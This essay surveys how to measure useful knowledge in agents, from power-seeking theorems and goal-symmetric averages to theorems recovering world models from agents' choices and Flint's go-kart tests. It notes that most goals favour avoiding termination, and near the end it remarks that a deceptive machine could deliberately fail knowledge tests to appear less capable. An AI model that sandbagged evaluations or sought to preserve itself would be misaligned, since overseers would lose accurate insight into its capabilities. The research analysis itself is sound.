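Suppose the rewards are independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent at a dead end has to stay there for ever, so a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average reward. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to a neighbouring position and stay there, it will choose the position with the higher reward. The higher of two such rewards is 2/3 on average, so the agent's starting position has a power of 2/3.

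These figures depend on how the goals are weighted. If the agent is certain to have the goal of reaching the dead end, the dead end has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a comparison that doesn't depend on the weights. They take a distribution over goals and form every version of it that shuffles which position gets which reward. One position has more power than another for "most" goals if, whatever the original distribution, at least as many shuffled versions give the first more power as give the second more power.

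The proof pairs off the versions of a goal. Suppose that, after some positions swap names, everything the agent can do from a poor position has a counterpart from a rich one. Swapping the rewards in the same way turns any version that favours the poor position into one that favours the rich position. No two versions turn into the same one, so at least as many versions favour the rich position as the poor one. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, being eaten leads only to a "game over" screen, while surviving keeps thousands of final positions within reach. For most goals, an agent that cares about its long-run average reward therefore does best to avoid being eaten immediately, although few of those goals resemble the game's real score.

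This vote weights every shuffled version equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions may be more likely than others, since people who design rewards usually try to specify good ones.

Asking what most people prefer can also give a different answer from averaging the value to everyone. Suppose knowing the weather is worth 0.01 more than knowing the colour of the fence to each of 99 people, and knowing the colour is worth 10 more than knowing the weather to one other person. Most of them prefer to know the weather, but the average value of knowing the colour is higher.

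### The same average for signals

*Natural Abstraction* applies these ideas to signals. Choosing a signal is like moving to a position from which the agent can reach certain results. The power of that position is the best expected utility the agent can achieve with the signal, averaged over goals.

In paulom's view, the weights should ideally be our beliefs about which goals an agent has, given, for example, its training. When we have no such beliefs, he looks for comparisons that hold under every distribution with a given symmetry. A distribution over goals has a symmetry if relabelling the outcomes in a certain way leaves the probabilities of the goals unchanged.

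His main result is that signal S is worth at least as much as signal T on average, under every such distribution, if one of the allowed relabellings turns everything attainable with T into something attainable with S. Write V(T, U) for the best expected utility that an agent with utility function U can attain with T, and gT and gU for what they become under the relabelling g. Relabelling the attainable results and the goal together changes nothing, so

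V(T, U) = V(gT, gU) ≤ V(S, gU)

Because U and gU are equally likely, averaging over all goals gives the result.

In the fence example, swapping "rain" with "red" exchanges the weather and colour signals, so the two are worth the same under any distribution that the swap leaves unchanged. If the distribution treats all four states alike, parity is worth the same too. More generally, under a distribution that treats all states alike, any two partitions are worth the same if their groups have the same sizes.

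### Majorities that run in a circle

paulom compares averages instead of taking votes between pairs of signals, because such votes can run in a circle. His example has three equally likely states, two actions and three noisy signals.

| Signal | State it always reveals | State it reveals half the time | State it never reveals for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |

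Whenever a signal doesn't reveal the state, it gives the same reading. After that reading from A, the agent knows only that the state is 2 or 3, and that 3 is twice as likely.

paulom assigns the utilities 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 to the six combinations of state and action in every possible order, which produces 120 different goals. A is more useful than B for 30 of these goals, B is more useful than A for 28, and the two are equally useful for 62. The three signals differ only in how the states are numbered, so B beats C and C beats A by the same margin.

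The explanation uses the stake in a state, which is the difference in utility between the two actions there. A can make an agent worse off only if she wants different actions in states 2 and 3, and B only if she wants different actions in states 1 and 2. Agents who want one action in state 1 and the other in states 2 and 3 favour A. Their votes are balanced by those of agents who want one action in state 3 and the other in states 1 and 2, who favour B. The vote therefore depends on agents who want one action in state 2 and the other in states 1 and 3. A leaves such an agent worse off than B does only if the stake in state 1 is smaller than both the stake in state 2 and twice the stake in state 3. With independent random utilities, the first condition holds half the time, so both hold less than half the time.

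This doesn't depend on paulom's choice of six numbers. If the utilities are independent draws from the same normal distribution, 39.8% of goals favour A over B, 35.2% favour B over A, and the rest are indifferent. According to paulom, requiring a larger majority doesn't remove the problem in general.

The vote in Turner and colleagues has a related limitation. For most goals, position 1 may have less power than position 2, and for most goals, position 2 may have less power than position 3. But these need not be the same goals, so the full ordering of the three positions need not hold for most goals.

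Ranking signals by expected value can't produce a cycle, because each signal gets a single number and numbers can be put in order. Averaged over all 120 goals, A, B and C have the same value. Ranking signals by their probability of being the best on a fixed list also avoids cycles, but that probability depends on which other signals are on the list.

### The fence under random goals

To compute an average for the fence, suppose the woman has two actions, and the utility of each action in each of the four states is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This treats umbrella problems, paint purchases and bets on parity equally, along with an enormous number of goals that nobody has ever had.

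If a signal tells her that the state is in a group of k states, she compares the two actions over that group. The group adds a quarter of the sum of k utilities to an action's expected utility, which is a normal variable with a standard deviation of √k/4. The larger of two independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation σ is σ/√π on average. Adding up the groups gives

average best expected utility = (1/(4√π)) · Σ √k

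where the sum runs over the groups in the partition.

| Signal | Bits about the state | Average best expected utility | Gain over no signal | Gain per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.282 | 0 | |
| One state separated from the other three | 0.811 | 0.385 | 0.103 | 0.127 |
| Weather, colour or parity | 1 | 0.399 | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| Two states separated, the other two together | 1.5 | 0.482 | 0.200 | 0.133 |
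| Everything | 2 | 0.564 | 0.282 | 0.141 |

The formula contains only the sizes of the groups, so it gives the weather no advantage over the colour, or over parity, which hardly anyone would want to know for its own sake. With symmetric weights, the average measures how much the woman knows, regardless of what she knows about. Flint had the same complaint about mutual information.

The resemblance to mutual information may be close. In a side note, paulom conjectures that under the most random distribution over goals, agents prefer signals in direct proportion to their mutual information with the outcomes. His distribution rescales each goal so that large utilities don't count for more. Here, this rescaling would divide every average in the table by about 2.74, leaving their ratios unchanged.

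He doesn't define "preferred in direct proportion". If it means that the average gain is proportional to the number of bits, it is false here, because the gain per bit in the table ranges from 0.117 to 0.141. Signals with more bits do always gain more in this example, but even that can fail with more states. Take ten equally likely states and the same kind of random goals. Sorting the states into five pairs gives about 2.32 bits and an average of 0.399. Identifying five of the states exactly and lumping the other five together gives fewer bits, about 2.16, but a higher average of 0.408.

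The conjecture could instead be about how often a signal is the best of its size. In the fence example, there are seven ways to divide the four states into two groups. For one goal in eight, the same action is best in every state, so it doesn't matter which division the woman uses. For every other goal, only one division is best, because it separates the states where one action is best from those where the other is. Each of the seven is equally likely to be that division. The weather is therefore no more likely to be best than a signal that separates one state from the other three, even though the weather carries more bits.

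These calculations concern the case where the outcome is the pair of state and action. They leave the conjecture open for worlds where different state-action pairs can lead to the same outcome.

The choice of symmetry matters too. *Natural Abstraction* notes that if a distribution treats all combinations of state and action alike, moving a state from a larger group to a smaller one never lowers a partition's average value. Weather therefore never does worse than the division into three and one. But if the distribution treats only the states alike, the division into three and one can do better. Suppose the woman is offered a ticket for 0.5 that pays 1 in one of the four states, each equally likely to be the winner. Knowing the weather is worth nothing, because it raises the probability of the winning state to 0.5 at most. A signal that singles out one state is worth 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.125 if that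 state is the winner and nothing otherwise, or about 0.031 on average.

### Weights that favour the weather

The weights must differ for the weather to rank above the colour. Suppose umbrella-like goals get a weight of 0.9, and bets that pay 1 for naming the colour get 0.1. Knowing the weather is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on average, and knowing the colour is worth 0.05. Knowing the parity is worth nothing, and knowing everything is worth 0.5. Most people would want this ranking, but it comes directly from the weights, and swapping them would put the colour above the weather.

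Averaging over goals requires a common scale as well as weights. Multiplying all of someone's utilities by ten doesn't change what she would choose, so we can't tell from her choices which scale is right. But if we multiply only the utilities of the colour bets by ten, knowing the colour is worth 0.5 on average, which is more than knowing the weather is worth. Rescaling every goal to the same size sets a common scale by convention.

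We could choose weights without consulting anybody's wishes by favouring simple goals. For example, a goal that takes one word to describe could count twice as much as a goal that takes two. In a language with basic words for the weather and the colour, parity needs both words, so naming the weather and naming the colour each get a weight of 0.4 and naming parity gets 0.2. But someone could speak a language with basic words for the weather and parity. "Red" would then mean rain with the first parity or dry weather with the second, so naming the colour would get the 0.2. Description lengths in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a fixed amount, so the choice of language matters less for very complicated goals, but this doesn't help with goals as short as these.

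The structure of the world might provide better weights, and *Natural Abstraction* mentions two arguments of this kind. Most of the things an agent might care about are far away, so information that bears on distant things should serve most goals. Information that exists in many copies should also matter to more agents. Information about the weather meets both conditions. If a town contains a hundred things that somebody might care about, and thirty of them depend on the weather but only one on the fence, a goal chosen at random from the list is thirty times as likely to involve the weather as the fence. But an argument that relies on counting needs a principled way to divide the world into things, because someone could list every flake of paint on the fence separately and reverse the result.

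We could also weight goals by how common they are among real agents. More people want to stay dry than want to match a neighbour's paint, for example, which anyone can check. This is the most sensible source of weights when the agents belong to a known population. But the answer then describes that population, and would be different for a population of decorators. If we don't know a machine's goals, a survey of other agents is evidence about them only to the extent that the machine resembles those agents.

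### Information that helps a system persist

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, object to all weights that come from outside the system. If a scientist assigns the system a goal, they argue, the useful information has meaning for the scientist and not for the system. They also reject taking the goal from evolution. On that view, a black spot in a frog's visual field means "fly" because snapping at such spots helped the frog's ancestors. They object that this would exclude anything that didn't evolve and would make meaning depend on the past.

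One proposal is to use a goal that belongs to the system itself, namely continued existence. It defines "semantic information" as the information a system has about its environment that it needs in order to persist. The test for this takes many copies of a system in its surroundings, breaks some of the correlation between each system and its surroundings, and lets events run for a chosen time. It then compares how well the systems last with and without this scrambling.

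A rock in a field would last as long in another field, so its correlations with its surroundings have almost no value. A hurricane would also last as long in a different place, provided it still had warm ocean below and cold air above. But moving a bird that has hidden food for the winter to another forest makes it more likely to starve, because its memories of where the food is no longer match its surroundings.

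Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure persistence by the entropy of the system's own final state. Lower entropy means the system has lasted better. A living thing can stay alive in only a tiny share of the arrangements its atoms could form, so if its state is spread over many arrangements, it is probably dead.

Suppose an animal knows which of two equally likely places contains food. If it eats, it ends up in one particular state, and if it doesn't, it decays into one of 1,024 equally likely states. With its knowledge intact, it always eats, so the final entropy is 0. If we scramble that knowledge, it finds the food half the time and the final entropy is 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 bits, so the one bit of knowledge lowers the final entropy by 6 bits.

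To find out which information matters, Kolchinsky and Wolpert merge states of the environment before they affect the system, as the assistant did with the patients in the merged medical test. They look for the merging that removes the most mutual information without changing how well the system survives. The mutual information that remains is semantic information. In their example, a system has one bit of information about where its food is and 1,000 bits about things that make no difference to its survival, so it has one bit of semantic information.

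This measure handles Flint's orbiting rock much better than counting bits does. The rock's marks may carry plenty of information about human affairs, but it scores low because it would last just as long with different marks. A camera that records the cosmos and never acts on the footage also scores low. A ship's map can still get credit even if one ship sinks, because the measure compares many runs, and crews with accurate maps survive more often.

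The fence's colour becomes irrelevant too, unless somebody's survival depends on it, but so does most of what people know. An astronomer's knowledge of a distant galaxy hardly helps her to stay alive, and a library would last just as long if its books were about something else. We could count the library and its readers as one system and choose a longer period, but then the result would depend on those choices. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that their measure depends on the system's boundary, the length of time observed and the situations the system starts in. They suggest choosing these to maximise the semantic information.

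It is also doubtful that the system sets the goal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert concede that the scientist chooses the measure of persistence, and that entropy is an imperfect choice. A human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a person who turned into a rhinoceros would count as having persisted. Virgo and colleagues let the observer choose the goal, and say that an organism's goal may be a fiction that stands in for a guess about how the organism evolved.

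Kolchinsky and Wolpert reply that a measure of persistence differs from an ordinary utility function because it applies to any physical system, and because an agent that acts over time nearly always has to exist to get what it wants. This brings their proposal back to usefulness across many goals, since almost all goals require survival. The Pac-Man result also supports this. But survival is only part of what each goal requires. The measure leaves out what the woman and the paint buyer still need to know once they are both safe.

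### Knowledge that depends on the knower's interests

Philosophers have linked knowledge and goals more directly. In *Knowledge*, Weatherson (2024) argues that if you know something, you may take it as given in every inquiry you are or should be conducting. Because some inquiries demand more caution than others, whether you know something can depend on what you are trying to find out or decide.

In his example, a man called Ragnar is choosing how to get to work. Walking is worth 0 in the rain and 5 in dry weather, and the bus is worth 3 in the rain and 4 in dry weather. If the chance of rain is 40%, walking is worth 3 on average and the bus 3.6, so he should take the bus even though it probably won't rain.

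If Ragnar knew it would stay dry, he could strike out the column for rain and walk. Weatherson calls this principle "Knowledge Allows Exclusion". Suppose the chance of rain is only 2%. Walking is then worth 4.9 and the bus 3.98, so he should walk whether or not he strikes out the column. Now suppose he is carrying a violin, and walking in the rain would be worth −100. Walking is now worth only 2.9, less than the bus, but he would still walk if he took dry weather as given. On this account, he may know on an ordinary morning that it will stay dry, but not know it when he has the violin, even if the forecast is the same.

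Weatherson supports the principle with a game. Two ice-cream sellers each choose one of five spots along a beach, and customers go to the nearer seller. A seller at either end always sells less than they would at the next spot in. If each seller knows that the other is rational, both can ignore the ends, and the middle is then the best choice whatever the other seller does. Game theorists accept this reasoning, and according to Weatherson it works only if knowing that something won't happen entitles you to ignore it.

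A critic could answer that nobody should ever leave out a possibility, and that every table needs a final column for "none of the above". Weatherson replies that such a column is often impossible to fill in. Someone planning a Super Bowl party can list the 32 teams that might win, but the party's value if none of them wins depends on whether the league cancels the game or admits a new team, and there is no sensible way to assign probabilities to those events. He adds that a person who never excludes anything can't treat anything as evidence either, which makes it hard to explain how her probabilities change.

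This account avoids the problem of weights because it uses the inquiries that the knower actually has or ought to have. But it gives interests almost the opposite role from the one Flint wanted. He hoped usefulness would decide which information counts as knowledge, whereas for Weatherson a fact that matters is harder to know, because more can go wrong if it is false. If the woman glances at the fence and sees that it is red, she can safely take that as given while she decides about her umbrella, so her decision doesn't stop her from knowing it. The paint buyer may have to look again, because he will waste his money if he misjudged the color in that light.

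Weatherson discusses an objection about sources that give relevant and irrelevant information together. If a newspaper reports both the forecast and the colour of a fence, and is equally reliable about both, a reader with a violin might come to know the colour but not the weather. The account also needs the knower's inquiries as an input, but in the case of Flint's robot vacuum cleaner, those inquiries are part of what an investigator is trying to find out.

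## Agents that succeed at many goals and the world models they contain

If someone could give Flint's robot vacuum cleaner any goal and watch what it did, its choices might reveal what it knows. Several theorems make this idea precise for agents that act over many steps, where each action affects what they can do next.

The theorems use Markov decision processes, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. These chances are the process's dynamics. When Rischel asked about judging models by their usefulness under many utility functions, a commenter replied with the result that you can compute all optimal value functions of such a process if and only if you know its dynamics up to isomorphism (the names of the states and actions don't matter). An optimal value function gives the most reward an agent with a particular goal can expect from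 each state.

### Reading a map from values

Anyone who knows the dynamics can work out the best plan for any reward function, and therefore that plan's value. Working out the dynamics from the values is easiest when chance plays no part. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends in a shop and nothing elsewhere, and each step counts half as much as the one before. If it can stay in the shop, the shop is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. A state worth 1 must then be one step from the shop, and a state worth 0.5 must be two steps away. Repeating this with the reward in each of the other states gives the complete map.

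*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis, contains the published form of the result. It uses visit distributions, which record how much time an agent with a given policy will spend in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's value is the sum of each state's time multiplied by its reward. According to the thesis, someone who has all the visit distributions from every state, at every discount rate, can reconstruct the dynamics apart from names and duplicate actions. If the dynamics involve no chance, one discount rate is enough.

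The commenter's version needs that last condition too. Suppose an agent at home can stay, go out, or toss a coin to decide between the two. Tossing the coin is never better than choosing the better of the other two actions. Unusually, then, removing it would leave the optimal value function unchanged under every reward function, although it would change the visit distributions.

### Agents that reach goals in several steps

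An observer can usually see an agent's choices but not its value functions. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) proved in *General agents need world models* that the choices alone determine an approximate model of the environment's dynamics if the agent is good enough at enough goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) revised the paper as *General agents contain world models*.

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its dynamics stay the same over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. The agent sees the state at every step and never chooses at random.

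The simplest goals are to be in one of a set of states, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these in a fixed order, and a goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine in a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer and alert her. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

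For every goal of depth up to n, the agent must satisfy

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · (best possible chance of success)

If the best possible chance of achieving a goal is 80% and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The condition concerns only the agent's performance and doesn't assume that it has beliefs, consistent preferences or any particular design.

### Finding where the agent switches

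Suppose a lever opens a gate 30% of the time, and an observer wants to recover this figure from a robot's choices. The observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives. Both involve pulling the lever ten times, but the first requires the gate to open at most k times and the second requires it to open more than k times. The robot has to commit to one alternative with its first action, which doesn't count towards the ten pulls. For example, pulling the lever once could select the first alternative, and waiting could select the second.

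The robot may have to find its way back to the lever between pulls. It has no time limit and can always return, so its best possible chance of success depends only on the lever.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | More than k |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | More than k |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | At most k |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | At most k |

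As the observer raises k, a perfect robot switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 3. The algorithm subtracts one half from 3 and divides by the ten pulls, which gives an estimate of 0.25. With a hundred pulls, the robot would switch at 30 and the estimate would be 0.295.

Suppose δ is 0.5, so the robot may do half as well as the best possible. With ten pulls it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate could be anything from 0.15 to 0.35. With a hundred pulls it has to switch between 28 and 32, which puts the estimate between 0.275 and 0.315. Even a poor agent's choices allow a close estimate if it keeps to the same δ on deep goals.

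For a transition with probability p, Richens and colleagues prove that

|estimate − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A test with a hundred pulls has a depth of 201, because each pull and its result count as two sub-goals and the first action adds one. When δ is 0.5, the bound for the lever is about 0.065, which is rather loose. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus 1/n.

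The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If the gate opened less than about 0.7% of the time, a perfect robot would choose "at most k" for every k, even with a hundred pulls, so this test couldn't distinguish between probabilities in that range. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with limited depth or imperfect success need not learn every unlikely transition.

### The experiments

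Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the algorithm, which compares runs of successes with runs of failures. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could have at most five results from any state. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

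| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition for any δ below 1. The algorithm still recovered better models from agents with more experience. The error was lower for agents that could handle deeper goals, and it fell with depth at about the rate the theorem would suggest.

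How good these figures are depends on what the average covers. The paper describes it as covering every combination of state, action and next state. For each state and action, the probabilities of the 20 next states add up to one, so guessing zero every time would give an average error of 0.05. Only the agents with the most experience clearly beat that. If the average instead leaves out impossible transitions, guessing zero would give an error of at least 0.2, and the results would look much better.

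The experiment also provides little evidence about whether agents acquire models, because Richens and colleagues built these agents to learn a model and plan with it. It tested whether the algorithm could recover that model from the agents' choices alone. The error hardly falls beyond a depth of 50, probably because more questions can't correct mistakes in the agent's own model.

### Goals that end at the next step

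The second theorem concerns agents whose goals must all be met immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent chooses perfectly for every such goal, its choices put no limits on the probability of any transition.

Suppose one lever opens the gate 30% of the time and another 20%. The best agent pulls the first, but it would also do so if the figures were 90% and 80%, so we can infer from its choice which lever is better but not how often either one works. The proof uses an extreme case in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, whatever those effects are, so the agent's choices give no information about the probabilities.

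Deeper goals let the observer measure probabilities instead of only ranking them, by varying k until the agent switches. The ticket prices in Wentworth's two-stage games served the same purpose, with only one decision per game. An agent can therefore reveal a probability without long plans if the observer can offer it bets at known odds.

### What the goals leave undetermined

The full family of goals includes tests for every transition, so the recovered model covers every transition. If the neighbour with the fence sometimes repaints it, one goal is to wait through ten days that begin with a red fence and see it turn blue on at most three of them. An agent that is good at every goal has to be good at this one, so its choices reveal the neighbour's habits as well as the weather's. The theorem shows that an agent needs broad knowledge to be good at a broad range of goals, and how broad that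 knowledge must be depends on which goals are included.

If we remove every goal that mentions the colour, and the colour affects nothing else, an agent that plans as if the fence were always red will do exactly as well as one that knows about the repainting. Its choices cannot show which of these models is true.

Researchers call two models value-equivalent if they give the same values where those values matter for some set of goals, even if their predictions about the world differ. *VPFlow* (2026) uses this idea to plan with imperfect models. The future states it predicts can differ from the true ones as long as their values match.

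Even the full family of goals doesn't require an agent to know everything about its environment. Suppose the state includes a barometer reading and the weather. An agent can predict how the pair will change, and reach every goal, without knowing whether the barometer affects the weather or the reverse at any given moment. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs this causal knowledge to adapt to changes in the environment, but not to pursue new goals in the same environment.

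Knowing the optimal policy for a single goal reveals little about an environment's dynamics. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) measures how much it reveals when all possible dynamics are equally likely at the start. If the rewards depend only on the states and aren't all equal, each policy is equally likely to be optimal, because renaming the actions in any state changes nothing else. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 5²⁰ policies, so learning which is optimal gives 20 · log₂ 5, or about 46 bits, while the dynamics contain 1,900 independent probabilities.

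### How many goals are enough

Many artificial agents learn what to do and how much each action is worth for each goal. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) worked out when these values determine the environment's dynamics.

Suppose an action can lead to three states, A, B and C, which are worth 0, 1 and 2 under some goal. If the agent values the action at 1, the action may always lead to B, or it may lead to A half the time and C half the time. A second goal under which only B has value would distinguish these two cases. In general, when actions have random outcomes, as many goals as there are states are enough to determine the probability of each outcome, provided the goals differ enough from one another.

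If chance plays no part, almost any single reward function is enough to work out where each action leads, because it gives each place a different value, which identifies the place. A maze with a reward only at the exit is an exception. Two places at the same distance from the exit have the same value, so the values can't be used to tell which of them an action leads to.

Values contain more information than choices, which matters because most training doesn't use ordered sequences of goals. In an early draft, Letcher, Richardson and Foerster argued that without such sequences, choices alone are not enough to recover the dynamics. They cited the theorem about immediate goals, which doesn't cover the goal of eventually reaching a place. Their conclusion also holds for that goal, because in the environments that Richens and colleagues consider, an agent can eventually reach any state with certainty,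 whether the gate opens 30% or 60% of the time.

Letcher and colleagues recovered nearly perfect world models from agents in a small simulated building. One goal was enough when the environment had no randomness, four when there was wind, and 20 when the agent could be teleported at random. They also trained a simulated robot arm on only four goals, all of which involved its position and not its speed. They then trained a new policy entirely inside the model recovered from that arm, and it could bring the arm to particular speeds almost as well as possible.

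In a different task, agents trained on speed and agents trained on position contained nearly identical models. This is some evidence that different goals can lead to the same knowledge. But an arm's speed affects where it will be next, so an agent trained on position has a reason to learn about speed. The woman with the umbrella has no such reason to learn about the fence.

### Agents that know only part of the world

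In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that it is unrealistic to expect one success rate to hold for every goal. They prove that, for any δ below 1, a suboptimal agent that bases its actions only on the present state and its goal will do worse than δ allows on some deep enough goal. Small shortfalls multiply, so an agent that is 99% as likely as the best agent to complete each of 300 independent sub-goals is only about 5% as likely to complete them all.

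So although the error bound of Richens and colleagues goes to zero with increasing n, no such agent can keep δ fixed as n increases indefinitely. Their result still applies at any depth where the agent meets the condition.

Lu and colleagues test one transition at a time, using goals whose highest possible chance of success depends only on that transition. For the lever, they compare the goal of exactly r openings with the goal of exactly r + 1. With ten pulls, a perfect robot first prefers the smaller number when r is 3. The probability of an opening must then lie between 3/11 and 4/11, and the estimate is the midpoint, 0.318.

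At a depth of 100, they report an error bound of 0.67%, compared with 5.31% for the earlier theorem. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because it uses the earlier bound that holds for every δ. Richens and colleagues had already shown that the error shrinks faster for agents that are nearly optimal.

The new test also requires the examiner to know the transition's true probability, or have a good estimate of it, to confirm that the agent has learned it correctly. The test could therefore show that a vacuum cleaner knows something its owners already know, but it couldn't uncover knowledge they lack.

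In one experiment, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door in a maze of 625 cells, at transitions that had passed the test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper. A model with large gaps can therefore be good enough for an agent whose goals don't involve them. Lu and colleagues suggest concentrating training on bottlenecks, the few transitions that many successful plans pass through. This would favour facts that matter to many goals, but the bottlenecks depend on where the goals are.

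### A model someone can recover and a model the agent uses

The theorem proves that an observer who knows what the agent would do for every relevant goal can calculate a world model from that knowledge. It does not prove that a model sits somewhere inside the agent and guides its plans, though the wording used to describe the result can give that impression. The conference version of the theorem paper states that general agents "are" world models, Richens and colleagues wrote "Agents = World models" on their poster, and the later version of the paper uses "contain".

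A robot could run on an enormous table that lists an action for every goal and every history. The lever's probability, 0.3, needn't appear anywhere in the table, but an observer can still recover it by looking up the robot's first action for each value of k. The robot doesn't need to recover this number, and it may have no way to use it for a task that isn't in the table.

For most environments such a table would be far too large to build, so real agents probably store something more compact. But that argument relies on a memory limit, as Wentworth's theorem does, and the theorem of Richens and colleagues has no such limit. They also say that their theorem doesn't show how an agent uses the model, or whether the agent plans with it.

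The method can also miss a model that the agent has. An agent might understand the lever perfectly and still choose badly because it plans badly. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent does badly at a set of goals, someone can always construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as good. So the behaviour alone doesn't show whether the agent has a false model or plans badly with a true one.

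Richens and colleagues describe a variant for recovering what an agent believes, true or not. If the agent has a model and its choices are nearly optimal according to that model, the same algorithm recovers the model. This would suit an investigator who wants to know what a machine has got wrong, but it can't show that the machine has a model, because it assumes so from the start.

Researchers can also look for a model inside the agent by training a second program to read features of the environment from the agent's internal activity. But it can be unclear whether the agent or the second program did the modelling. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem because their algorithm is the same for every agent and needs only the agent's choices. Relying on choices is a serious weakness for Flint's purposes, though, because a deceptive machine could deliberately fail the tests and seem to know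 less than it does.

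## Information an agent can reach and compute with

A machine can store information it has no practical way to use. Definitions based on ideal expected utility don't account for this, because they assume an agent that finds the best plan for a signal, however much work that takes.

Suppose someone re-encodes a signal S by turning each reading s into a new reading r(s), with a different new reading for each old one. Any plan α for the old signal gives a plan α′ for the new one that produces the same behaviour:

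α′(a | r(s)) = α(a | s)

Σₛ α′(a | r(s)) · P(s | ω) = Σₛ α(a | s) · P(s | ω)

The same step works in reverse, so the two signals have the same value in every decision problem. They also carry the same number of bits.

The ship's map can't rank above footage that someone could use to draw it. An encrypted copy of the footage, stored with its key, ranks equal to the footage. But the map is the only one of the three that a navigator could use at a glance.

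### The fence as a cipher

The fence example contains a simple cipher, in which parity is the weather encrypted with the fence's colour as the key. A record of parity and colour can be converted into a record of weather and colour, and back again, so both are worth 0.5 to the woman with the umbrella. Parity alone is worth nothing to her. Value is therefore an accurate measure when she lacks the key, but it doesn't count the computation needed to use a key she has.

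*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) discusses RSA, a scheme in which anybody can encrypt a message with a public key but, in practice, only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. With unlimited computation, someone could recover the message from the encrypted text and the public key alone. The encrypted text therefore has as much mutual information with any other fact as the plain text does.

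RSA is secure only if certain calculations are hard, which nobody has proved. *Fully Quantum Computational Entropies* (2025) shows that the gap between having data and being able to reach it doesn't depend on such assumptions. One quantum system can contain all the data in another, but nobody with a limited number of gates (elementary computing steps) can adequately access it. The proof counts possibilities, and a similar argument works for ordinary bits. There are so many reversible ways to re-encode strings of 100 bits that specifying one typically takes about 10³² bits. A program that undoes a typical re-encoding has to be about that long, which is far more than any computer can store.

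### Moving an agent into a different world

Flint's action-based definition avoids the problem by looking at what an agent does. In one of his examples, a computer has to send a single message to a satellite. At first, the computer has a fair chance of finding the satellite wherever it is. As the computer narrows its estimate of the satellite's position, it commits to that estimate, and just before it transmits, it will succeed only if the estimate is right. Learning has made the computer's success depend more on how the world actually is.

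Flint turned this into a test. An agent starts in one environment and is moved without warning to another, where its performance is compared with how it would have done if it had started there. This is repeated for many similar environments. The agent has accumulated knowledge to the extent that the move systematically makes it do worse.

He applied the test to three go-karts approaching a right turn that suddenly becomes a left turn. One uses a camera to model the track and plan ahead, so it has already partly committed to turning right. Another drives straight until it hits a wall, corrects its course a little and carries on. The third drives like the second but also records all its sensor data on a hard drive. The times in this table are invented for illustration.

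| Go-kart | Left turn from the start | Left turn after the switch | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models the track | 10 seconds | 14 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Drives into walls | 18 seconds | 18 seconds | 0 |
| Drives into walls and records data | 18 seconds | 18 seconds | 0 |

The recording kart has more mutual information with the track than the modelling kart does, but it scores zero because its data never affects its driving. The test therefore ranks a model above a recording, which ranking by bits or by value could not do. The modelling kart loses time but is still the fastest after the switch, so the lost time doesn't mean that its model was a disadvantage.

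The test can wrongly classify other kinds of adaptation as knowledge. If a houseplant has bent towards a window and someone turns its pot round, it gets less light than a plant that grew in that position from the start. By Flint's test, the bent plant has accumulated knowledge of where the window is. Some people may accept this, but it is very different from the understanding of human psychology that worried him.

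Flint himself rejected the definition because it fails to account for a crew that draws a map and then loses it when their ship sinks. Moving the crew to another coast would not reveal that they had drawn the map.

The test gives the desired answer about the fence, but only if it takes each person's goal as an input. Suppose the woman has seen that the fence is red, and someone repaints it blue before she decides about her umbrella. She will decide just as well as before, so she gets no credit under the test for knowing the colour. A buyer who has already mixed red paint will do worse, and so does get credit. The test needs the goal to separate these cases because "doing worse" means doing worse at that person's goal.

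### What an object contains and who can get at it

A commenter on Flint's post pointed out that his examples mix the question of how much knowledge an object contains with the question of how easily a given agent could extract it. The lost map contains knowledge that nobody can reach, and the hard drive contains knowledge that the kart carrying it can't use. Anyone who retrieved the drive would see accurate recordings, so Flint's reason for counting the lost map as knowledge applies to the drive too.

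The commenter saw a separate difference in how much work remains once someone has the object. A driver can plan from a map almost immediately, but with sensor data must first compute the shape of the track. This difference is a matter of degree and doesn't depend on whether anyone ever uses the object.

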